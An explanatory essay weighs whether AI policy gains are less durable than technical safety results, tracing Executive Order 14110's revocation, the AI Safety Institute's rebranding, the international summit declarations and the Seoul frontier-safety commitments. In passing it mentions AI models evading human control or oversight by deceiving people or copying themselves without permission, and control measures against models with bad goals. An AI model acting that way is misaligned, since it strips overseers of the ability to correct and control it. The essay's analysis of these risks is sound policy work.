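# Whether AI policy gains are easier to lose than technical safety results

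## The argument and the distinctions it depends on

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Most people in the field do one of two kinds of work. Technical alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. People in AI governance work on the rules, institutions and agreements under which companies and states build those systems. Both areas are short of money and skilled people, so funders and people choosing a career have to decide which should get the next dollar or year of work.

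One argument for favouring technical research over policy work is that policy gains are easier to lose. A new president can cancel an order on the first day in office, even if a predecessor's staff spent months preparing it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's main order on AI. Nobody can cancel a published method that way. The argument combines several claims that can be true or false separately, and words like "last" and "lose" mean different things when applied to policy and to research.

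### What the two kinds of work produce

A technical result is a method, finding, tool or dataset that helps make AI systems safer or easier to understand. To produce one, a researcher might train a model on human judgements of its answers, build a second model that helps people check the first, or trace the internal computations that lead to an answer (interpretability). Others work on control, which means monitoring and access limits that should prevent harm even from a model with bad goals. The field is small. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts it at around 2% of published AI papers and roughly $100 million a year.

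Governance work is more varied. LawAI's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists licensing regimes, safety practices inside AI companies, controls on the inputs to AI development, new domestic and international institutions, and agreements between states. Much of this work is itself research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) maps the strategic situation and lists open questions about four dangers: failure to control powerful AI, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. Advocates and officials ultimately hope for a policy gain, meaning a law, order, institution or commitment that its supporters expect to reduce risk from AI.

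Policy gains and technical results are harder to separate than the argument requires. The first part of *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of forum posts, describes the plan that its author and colleagues were following in 2024. They would gain time through conditional promises from AI companies, use that time to get useful work out of moderately powerful AI systems, and then apply that work to the remaining technical and political problems. Tests for dangerous capabilities gave governments and the public a reason to act, and without them a company could not keep a promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability.

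### How each instrument ends

Policy gains come in several legal forms, and how hard a gain is to cancel depends heavily on the form.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What cancelling it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The US president, as an instruction to federal agencies, without a vote in Congress | A later order from the same president or a successor |
| Agency rule | A government agency, using powers that a statute gives it | Usually a new round of public notice, comment and published reasons; courts and the legislature can also strike a rule down |
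| Statute | A legislature, in the US with the president's signature or over a veto | A new statute that passes through the same steps, or a court ruling that the old one is unconstitutional |
| Treaty | States, each of which ratifies by its own procedure | Withdrawal, usually after a notice period that the treaty sets |
| Voluntary commitment | A company, or several together, by public promise | A decision by the company |

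Revocation, the formal cancelling of a measure by someone with the authority to do so, is possible in every row, but its difficulty varies greatly. The European Union's AI Act counts as a statute here, so the EU would have to legislate again to repeal it. A responsible scaling policy is among the easiest measures to revoke. In it, an AI company promises to test its models as they grow more capable and to hold back if the tests show danger, but the company can rewrite that promise whenever it likes.

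### Four premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the case for putting technical work first runs as follows.

1. Governments and companies can reverse policy gains.
2. Technical results persist, and later researchers build on them.
3. Other things equal, work whose product lasts longer is worth more.
4. Other things are roughly equal.

So marginal effort, the next unit of money or labour that someone has to place, should go to technical work.

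The word "marginal" limits the conclusion, so someone could accept it and still want every existing governance team to carry on. Premise 4 assumes more than it seems to, because its "other things" include how much each kind of work would reduce risk if it succeeded, how likely it is to succeed, what it costs, and whether anybody uses the result. A rule that binds every leading developer for four years may well do more good than a method that lasts forty years but that no developer has to adopt.

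A supporter could defend premise 4 by pointing to incentives. Unsafe products are hard to sell, so companies have commercial reasons to adopt a cheap safety technique once somebody has invented it. Lobbying, by contrast, pits a small movement against an industry that raises hundreds of billions of dollars. If this is right, getting a technical result adopted takes almost no extra effort, while winning a policy takes a lot, even if nobody later revokes it. But the supporter would have to admit that people can't easily switch between the two kinds of work. Those with a talent for machine-learning research seldom have a talent for persuading legislators, and for many people that decides which to pursue before they consider how long the gains will last.

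The four-premise version is a reconstruction. The writers discussed below supply parts of it, but none states it in full, and several reject its conclusion.

### Who holds which part

The claim that policy gains are reversible is the best-supported part of the argument. The second part of *Have we already lost?* (2026) recalls many hopeful developments in US AI policy that the new administration then "explicitly opposed and or revoked". Its author also helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies and now thinks such promises are unlikely to hold, because many companies' versions never mention ending a deployment and Anthropic, the AI company that pioneered them, has loosened its own. In February 2025, Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* declared the 2023 playbook for safety policy obsolete. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026) doubts any strategy that gives government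 the leading role, and cites the recent conflict between the US Department of War and Anthropic. This distrust of government goes further than a worry about cancelled orders, but *Foundational Beliefs* recommends a portfolio of strategies rather than a general shift to technical research.

People who accept that policy gains are reversible can draw different lessons from this. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, wrote that policymakers' interest "has waxed and waned dramatically", and concluded that advocates should draft blueprints for the next upswing and look for proposals that also serve other political goals. Leicht, in *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, held that a less contentious position is more robust to "future changes in power". If so, reversibility depends partly on which allies advocates seek and how they frame their position, and premise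 1 is a matter of degree.

Support for premise 2, that technical results persist, is thinner. The closest thing to a direct statement of the contrast comes from outside AI safety. Jankowski, writing on a personal site about what companies had spent to comply with Biden's order, called much of the compliance-specific work wasted and advised firms to shift engineers to "durable infrastructure work that survives the regulatory cycle". He was concerned with business costs, so his advice shows little more than that the intuition is a natural one. *Making a conservative case for alignment* offers a political reason to expect technical work to last. It argues that alignment research makes AI systems more useful, requires no slowdown, and suits conservatives and liberals alike. If so, a change of government should threaten alignment research less than it threatens regulation.

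IFP grants in its essay that critics are right to fault safety proposals for relying on "brittle, top-down control", such as requiring a licence for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. It calls for more technical projects that assume dangerous capabilities will spread quickly. "Brittle" here need not mean easy to revoke, since a licensing law could stay in force for decades and still fail once anyone can run a dangerous model cheaply.

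*Have we already lost?* gives evidence against premise 2. It reviews the ambitious technical programmes of 2024, including attempts to reverse-engineer the internal workings of neural networks, and finds that none "has really paid off in a massive way". The first part of the series does report that more improvised, empirical alignment work has gone better than expected. Its author, the only one cited here who reviews both governance and technical work, therefore reports mixed technical returns alongside the policy losses that make governance look fragile.

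### Lintz and the flipped board

*The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025), the forum post that did most to tie these worries to the events of January 2025, does not fit the argument neatly either. It listed seven developments: shorter forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, the Trump presidency, models that improve their answers by computing for longer, the efficient Chinese models from DeepSeek, huge spending on data centres, more use of unreleased models inside AI companies, and the near absence of catastrophic risk from public debate. Lintz argued that together these made many governance strategies obsolete, "and probably some technical safety strategies too".

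Lintz lowered the value assigned to several kinds of policy work: work with the EU and the UK, international agreements not designed with Trump in mind, and national legislation modeled on California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Only part of this is due to a president who cancels policies. DeepSeek's efficiency, for instance, weakened the case for governing AI through computing power, regardless of who was president. In technical work, Lintz expected researchers outside the leading companies to lose access to the best models and so contribute less. A commenter disagreed, arguing that openly available models had moved closer to the frontier and that researchers inside the companies mostly seemed worse placed than those outside.

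Lintz accepted that policy had suffered a severe setback but did not conclude that marginal effort should go to technical research in general. The advice was mostly to change the kind of political work, with more focus on public communication, demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, contacts in the new administration, and proposals to suit it. Lintz also recommended jobs inside leading labs, partly for the access to advanced models.

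The post also gives a reason to doubt premise 3, that what lasts longer is worth more. Lintz urged people to favour work that would have an effect within the next few years and to discount heavily any plan that needs longer. If the dangerous period is that close, durability beyond it has no value, and a rule that survives one presidential term may last long enough. Technical results would also have less time to build on one another.

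### Those who reach the opposite conclusion

In August 2023, well before the revocation, the post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argued that making one AI system safe does not stop somebody else from building an unsafe one. Unless the first safe system forcibly prevents all others, which no leading lab appeared to be planning, only regulation can stop them, and it would be needed even if someone had solved alignment. On that view premise 4 fails outright, because the two kinds of work serve different purposes and only one is essential. A commenter answered that well-aligned AI with a head start could build defences no latecomer would overcome. The commenter also thought research demonstrating the danger might be the most powerful tool for changing government policy, in which case some technical work is also policy work.

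The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, has gone against the argument by moving from technical alignment to informing policymakers and the public. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, cites this change, which MIRI made because it considers catastrophe extremely likely without an international effort to suspend frontier research. The post also reports that the campaign group ControlAI wrote unprompted to British parliamentarians, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement on extinction risk. Signing a statement falls far short of passing a law, but these figures are evidence against the assumption that political work takes too many resources to be practical.

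*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* makes the strongest objection to premise 4 ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe). Its author writes that "safety research without regulation is optional." If cautious labs adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless labs skip them, the reckless labs pull ahead and use their better models to extend their lead. Strong research with weak policy could then leave a more reckless lab in front than weak research would have. This argument is a chain of scenarios without data on which labs adopt which safeguards, and its author concedes that even the worst labs might adopt some of the research, or that safeguards might not slow anyone much. But the claim that adoption is optional doesn't depend on the rest of the chain, and it is enough to cast doubt on premise 4.

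### Three distinctions

Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things as having lasted. An idea is recorded knowledge, such as a paper or a legal text, and a practice is that knowledge in force or in use. If a company publishes a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, runs it for a year, and then switches it off because it slows the product, the idea survives but the practice has ended. Likewise, the text of a revoked executive order remains in the archives for anyone to copy. The usual argument compares policy practices, which revocation ends, with technical ideas, which nobody can revoke. This calls premise 2 into question, because technical results may persist only on paper and not in use. A method can also become obsolete while it is still in print, because developers have replaced the systems it was made for.

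Persistence is the chance that a measure is still in force, or a method still in use, after a given time. Counterfactual persistence subtracts the chance that the same thing would have existed by then anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 95% chance of being in use after five years, but another team would have found it with 90% probability. Its inventors added 5 percentage points. If a law has a 50% chance of being in force after five years and would have had a 10% chance without the campaign behind it, the campaigners added 40 points, so they made the larger difference even though the law is less durable. Such duplication of technical work is plausible. A commenter on *Have we already lost?* noted that big labs publish late or not at all, so an outsider's finding may well not be new. This distinction puts premise 3 at risk, because the premise values duration without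 accounting for what would have happened otherwise. Any full comparison of the two kinds of work has to include that.

Finally, a policy's effects can end before its text is repealed, or continue afterward. The Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law that funds clean energy among other things, is an example from outside AI. In a discussion hosted by Lawfare, a publication on law and security, in the first days of Trump's second term, a speaker estimated that the government had already made 86 or 87 percent of the law's grants, and thought that a new order froze the remaining $18 billion or so. Part of the law's effect had stopped even though Congress had not changed the statute. This is a quick form of policy drift, in which a measure loses effect because circumstances or enforcement change while its text stays the same. Effects can also outlast the text, since anything recipients had already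 built with the money would remain even if Congress repealed the act. Outcome immutability is the degree to which a measure's effects remain after it is revoked. Premise 1 covers only reversal, so it overstates the loss where effects outlast the text and understates it where the text outlasts its effects.

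## What the revocation of Executive Order 14110 undid and what it left in place

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order gave instructions to many agencies, and the revocation affected each part differently because the agencies had made different amounts of progress. By the time Trump took office, some had finished their work, others had only proposed to act, and a few had started work that no longer depended on the order.

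### What the order required

For people worried about catastrophic risk, the most important part was section 4.2. There Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that does well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to describe their training plans and say who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which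 testers attack a model to find dangerous or faulty behaviour.

The order used a compute threshold as a stopgap because a company knows before training how much computation it will use but can only guess what the model will be able to do. Until Commerce defined better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who owned a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second in one data centre also had to report its location and capacity. A cluster at that cut-off, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

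Congress had never passed a law requiring these reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from industry to find out whether it can supply the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that handled the reports, explained in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products. The government therefore needed to know who was developing the strongest models, whether the models worked reliably, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. For cloud computing, Biden used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, and to make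 their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

Many of the other instructions were tasks with deadlines. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on generative AI, secure software development and red-teaming. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for checking whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Treasury had 150 days to report on how banks should manage AI-related cyber risk, and the defence and homeland security departments had to try out AI systems for finding and fixing flaws in government software.

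Commerce moved fairly fast at first. BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline for starting the reports. According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), developers had told the department about their test results, training plans and clusters by the order's first anniversary. BIS did not propose a permanent system until 11 September 2024. Under the proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the following six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven reports with nothing new in them. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 but raised the network speed at which a cluster counts from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin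 Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

### How Trump removed it

Trump revoked Order 14110 through Order 14148, which he signed on inauguration day, 20 January 2025. Some secondary accounts instead name Order 14179, which he signed three days later and which deals only with AI. Section 2 of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists Order 14110 as item (ggg), one of 78 orders and memoranda revoked together. The same text starts on page 8237 of volume 90 in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). In a letter to the Speaker of the House that March, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump reported that Order 14148 had revoked the AI order. The confusion probably comes from the opening of Order 14179, in which Trump claims to revoke "certain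 existing AI policies and directives". Section 5 of that order, in the Federal Register (2025), already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

Revoking an order ends the president's instruction, but a memo or report that an agency produced under it normally stands until someone with authority withdraws it. Trump therefore ordered reviews as well. In section 3(b) of Order 14148, he directed the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had done under all 78 items. Under section 5(a) of Order 14179, his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser had to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the AI order and identify any that might hinder American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every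 available exemption until they had done so.

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported in June 2025 that the administration had kept several activities from the Biden years, even though the rhetoric had changed.

| Group | Component | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended at once | Reports from developers and cluster owners | The duty ended on 20 January 2025 | Trump administration |
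| Replaced | Budget-office memos M-24-10 and M-24-18 | Trump ordered their revision on 23 January 2025; M-25-21 and M-25-22 took their place in April 2025 | Federal Register |
| Renamed and redirected | AI Safety Institute | It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 | FedScoop |
| Untouched | NIST guidance and completed reports | Agencies had published them by October 2024, and the revocation withdrew none | Department of Commerce |
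| Untouched | Trained staff | Commerce hired them in 2024, and the revocation dismissed none | Department of Commerce |

### What became of the reports, memos and guidance

The reporting duty was the clearest loss. From 20 January 2025, Commerce had no instruction to require reports from developers, and the rule that would have set up a standing reporting system was unfinished. The AGORA database of AI policies lists the rule as proposed in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from November 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the rule was still on BIS's regulatory agenda for spring 2025. However, its list mixes proposed, nearly final and completed items, so the entry is poor evidence that anyone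 still meant to issue the rule. Neither source records a final version.

Commerce kept what it had already learned from the survey. That lasting gain is small and shrinks every year, because officials can learn little about the systems of late 2026 from a report on a model from early 2024. The revocation also left the underlying legal powers in place. In his letter to the Speaker, Trump confirmed that the national emergency over cyberattacks, the legal basis for the cloud provisions, remained in effect. A later president could send developers a new survey without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

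The two memos came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and set rules for how federal agencies use AI (M-24-10) and buy it (M-24-18). Trump gave OMB 60 days to make them fit the new policy. M-25-21, which replaced the first, kept much of its content. Agencies still need a chief AI officer and a public inventory of their AI uses. They must still test a system and assess its impact before relying on it for decisions with serious effects on people, and monitor it afterwards. OMB dropped the separate duties to reduce algorithmic discrimination and, where practicable, to let people opt out in favour of a human. These rules cover the government's own use of AI, so they do little about how companies develop dangerous models. Still, this is a case where the next administration rewrote a policy but kept most of its requirements.

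The documents that agencies had already finished no longer depended on the order. By October 2024 NIST and the AI Safety Institute had published voluntary frameworks for managing the risks of generative AI and dual-use models, and Commerce had reported on models whose weights anyone can download. The Patent and Trademark Office had issued guidance on inventions made with AI. NIST can revise its guidance at any time, but it can't recall the copies that people already have. Like a published safety method, the guidance remains available, but no developer has to adopt it. Commerce had also released software for improving the safety of AI systems, so the short-lived order produced a technical result that outlasted it.

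### The AI Safety Institute and what it became

The Department of Commerce created the AI Safety Institute by administrative decision, though politically the institute was part of the order. Section 4.1 of the order lists NIST's tasks without mentioning an institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute separately, two days after Biden signed the order, as the law firm Husch Blackwell's note *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency* points out. Commerce would set it up through NIST, at Biden's direction, to support the responsibilities he had just given the department. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* says the order created the institute, but the primary documents don't support this. If the order had created it, the institute would have outlived the legal act that founded it, which would be a point in favour of building institutions.

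Being outside the order gave the institute very little protection. No statute required Commerce to have such an institute, and a new secretary could have closed it almost as easily as Trump revoked the order. It survived mainly because the new administration had a use for it. Being outside the order did help in one respect, because closing the institute would have required a separate decision that nobody made.

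On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop judged its main role to be largely the same. CAISI would continue to write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with AI companies and evaluate their models, with a focus on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Some of the duties MeriTalk listed had more to do with competition between states: checking adversaries' AI systems for back doors and foreign influence, working for US dominance of international AI standards, and opposing foreign rules that it considered burdensome to American technology.

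By late 2026 the center had lost two directors and other staff, and had stopped publishing its research. One director left within days of his appointment in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August members of Congress began asking why the center's reports on the safety of particular AI systems no longer appeared. In November an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

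It also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is that Trump ordered agencies in late September to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

Control of the center was also shifting. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a 12 October 2026 report by The Information, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three senior CAISSI staff were now to move to the White House and report to them. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with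 Commerce. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute findings on matters such as bioweapons, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. By November there was little evidence for the second view, and the budget was still $10 million. But the center had stopped publishing before the October plan became public, so the move can't fully explain why it stopped.

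CAISI still has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, and Trump issued his own order on such testing in June 2026. The institute has persisted if that only means that it exists and does some testing. But when a testing body publishes nothing, outsiders can check neither the models nor the tests, and much of its original value is lost even if no one abolishes it. This is close to policy drift, in which a policy's effects change while its legal text stays the same, except that the institute never had a legal text of its own.

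Congress may give the center a basis in statute. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to write it into law, under yet another name, with $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the center needed. The committee also voted 29 to 0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power and data and which began as a pilot under Biden's order. A committee vote is an early step, but a statute would put the center in a much stronger position. Obernolte was also drafting, with the Democrat Lori Trahan, a broader bill that would combine a legal basis for the center with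 preemption of many state AI laws, so making the center more secure might mean losing policy gains in the states.

### Why the order was exposed

No statute required most of what Biden had ordered. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to ask for the reports but did not oblige any president to do so, and once Trump withdrew the instruction, nobody could sue to restore it. Congress would have had to require the reports by law to keep them going under a president who did not want them.

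A final rule from BIS would have helped somewhat. The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposal, which left the bureau a little over three months to finish the rule before the inauguration. If it had, Trump's officials would have had to withdraw a rule as well as revoke an order. The bureau's AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era control on exports of advanced chips, shows the limits of such protection. The bureau had already issued that rule, and the new administration simply announced that it would repeal it. The spring 2025 agenda has one entry for rescinding the rule and another for its replacement. The administration would probably have treated a final reporting rule the same way. While the repeal was pending, officials could have used the exemptions that Trump had called for in Order 14179, so that the rule remained formally in force but had little effect.

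The order was also strongly identified with the Democratic Party. In section 2, Biden tied AI policy to equity and civil rights, cited his own order on racial equity, and called for collective bargaining over the use of AI at work. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it. Order 14148 contains no argument about AI. It opens with an attack on diversity programmes and lists the AI order straight after one on COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers. Three days later, in Order 14179, Trump objected to "engineered social agendas" in AI systems. He did not object in either order to the government knowing the results of companies' tests for weapons risks.

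Republicans have since supported some of the same work under other names. The administration kept the institute, renaming it CAISI, and Obernolte's bill to make it permanent passed its committee with no votes against. This fits Leicht's view that less contentious positions are more likely to survive changes of power, and it suggests that Biden put the reporting requirement at greater risk by including it in such a broad order. This is only one case, though, and the administration kept testing under voluntary agreements with AI companies but ended mandatory reporting.

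## Summit agendas and voluntary company commitments

Trump had to sign an order to end Executive Order 14110. Many other policy gains of 2023 and 2024 never had legal force, so they can stop working without anyone revoking them. They include the declarations that governments signed at four international AI summits and the promises that AI companies made around those summits.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

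The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covered the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned problems in keeping AI under control and aligned with human intent. They agreed only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write their own risk-based policies, and meet again.

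At Seoul in May 2024, ministers became more specific. Their statement, reprinted in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes the severe risks that a model might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds above which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. They also made innovation and inclusivity priorities alongside safety, so the agenda was already broader than at Bletchley.

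The Paris statement of February 2025 was titled "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, it called for wider access to AI and for technology that is transparent, safe, secure and trustworthy. It also mentioned AI's energy use, which ministers had already raised at Seoul. The BBC's summary mentions no thresholds for severe risk.

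A year later, the New Delhi summit focused on AI's benefits for development. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) never uses the words "risk" or "safety", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. One sentence closely resembles a line from the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In the New Delhi version, they wrote that deepening their understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" remained important.

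| Text | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

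New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2024. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 endorsers for the New Delhi text, two more than the embassy's list. China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, which covered severe risk in more detail than the other three summit texts. All three powers signed the New Delhi text, which committed them to the least.

The two governments that refused to sign in Paris did so "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The US gave no official reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and put growth ahead of safety. The UK complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not address hard questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated that explanation in a letter to a member of the House of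 Lords five months later. If the British explanation was sincere, it supports the view that the Paris text was weak on severe risk. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC he found it hard to see what the government disagreed with, and Downing Street had to deny that it was following Washington.

The summit agenda softened after Seoul, and by New Delhi the text no longer mentioned severe risk. Some people reject the idea that it softened. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presented the change as progress, because India had "widened the lens" to economic growth and social inclusion. The Australian government, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, described the Paris text as building on Bletchley and Seoul. These accounts are partly right, since the governments at Bletchley had already welcomed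 policies to help developing countries and close the digital divide, but a broader agenda would still have included severe risk.

It was also a smaller loss than the change of wording suggests, because the Bletchley signatories had taken on almost no duties. The more concrete loss was the plan for thresholds, which governments abandoned without having to withdraw from anything.

### What the summits started

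The British government told the UK Parliament that it had commissioned a "State of the Science" report around the time of the Bletchley summit. That report, led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, became the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support further reports. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the latest in February 2026, the same month that governments endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk".

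The report may have lasted partly because it imposes no duties on anyone. Governments that disagree about regulation can all accept a summary of research. As with NIST's guidance, nobody can withdraw the editions already published. Future editions are less certain, because each one needs government backing and experts willing to write it.

The British government also launched the world's first AI Safety Institute in 2023. At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they wanted a network of such bodies, which could share test methods, datasets and information about models. The network still exists, but the word "safety" has largely gone from the names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later. In December 2025 the members renamed the network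 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the shared technical work but not its purpose. Members can defend measurement to a government that dislikes talk of safety, so the change may have helped the network survive. It also means they can more easily drop catastrophic risk later, without changing the name again.

### Promises that companies made at Seoul

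On the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If nothing could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signers kept the right to change their approach, provided they published the change and their reasons.

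Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, including 10 of the original 16, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research group that tests AI models, had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The 12 include Nvidia, which had not yet published its framework when METR listed the signers in March 2025, a month after the deadline.

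Publishing a framework is also a weak test of whether a company kept its promise. In February 2025 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most signers had failed to meet every part of the commitment, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). It named Meta, xAI and Mistral. The most demanding part was the promise to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six companies, fewer than a third of the signers, had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Two months later, Anthropic changed its policy.

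### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

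Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report the company's reasoning that if it paused alone, less careful developers could overtake it, and the world might end up less safe. The old policy had also created perverse incentives. This could happen because staff have a reason not to find a dangerous capability if finding one can halt their company's work. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports external review* reports that Anthropic also said it had become hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold. The new policy relies more on Risk Reports, in which the company publishes its own assessment of the dangers.

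Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise it. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

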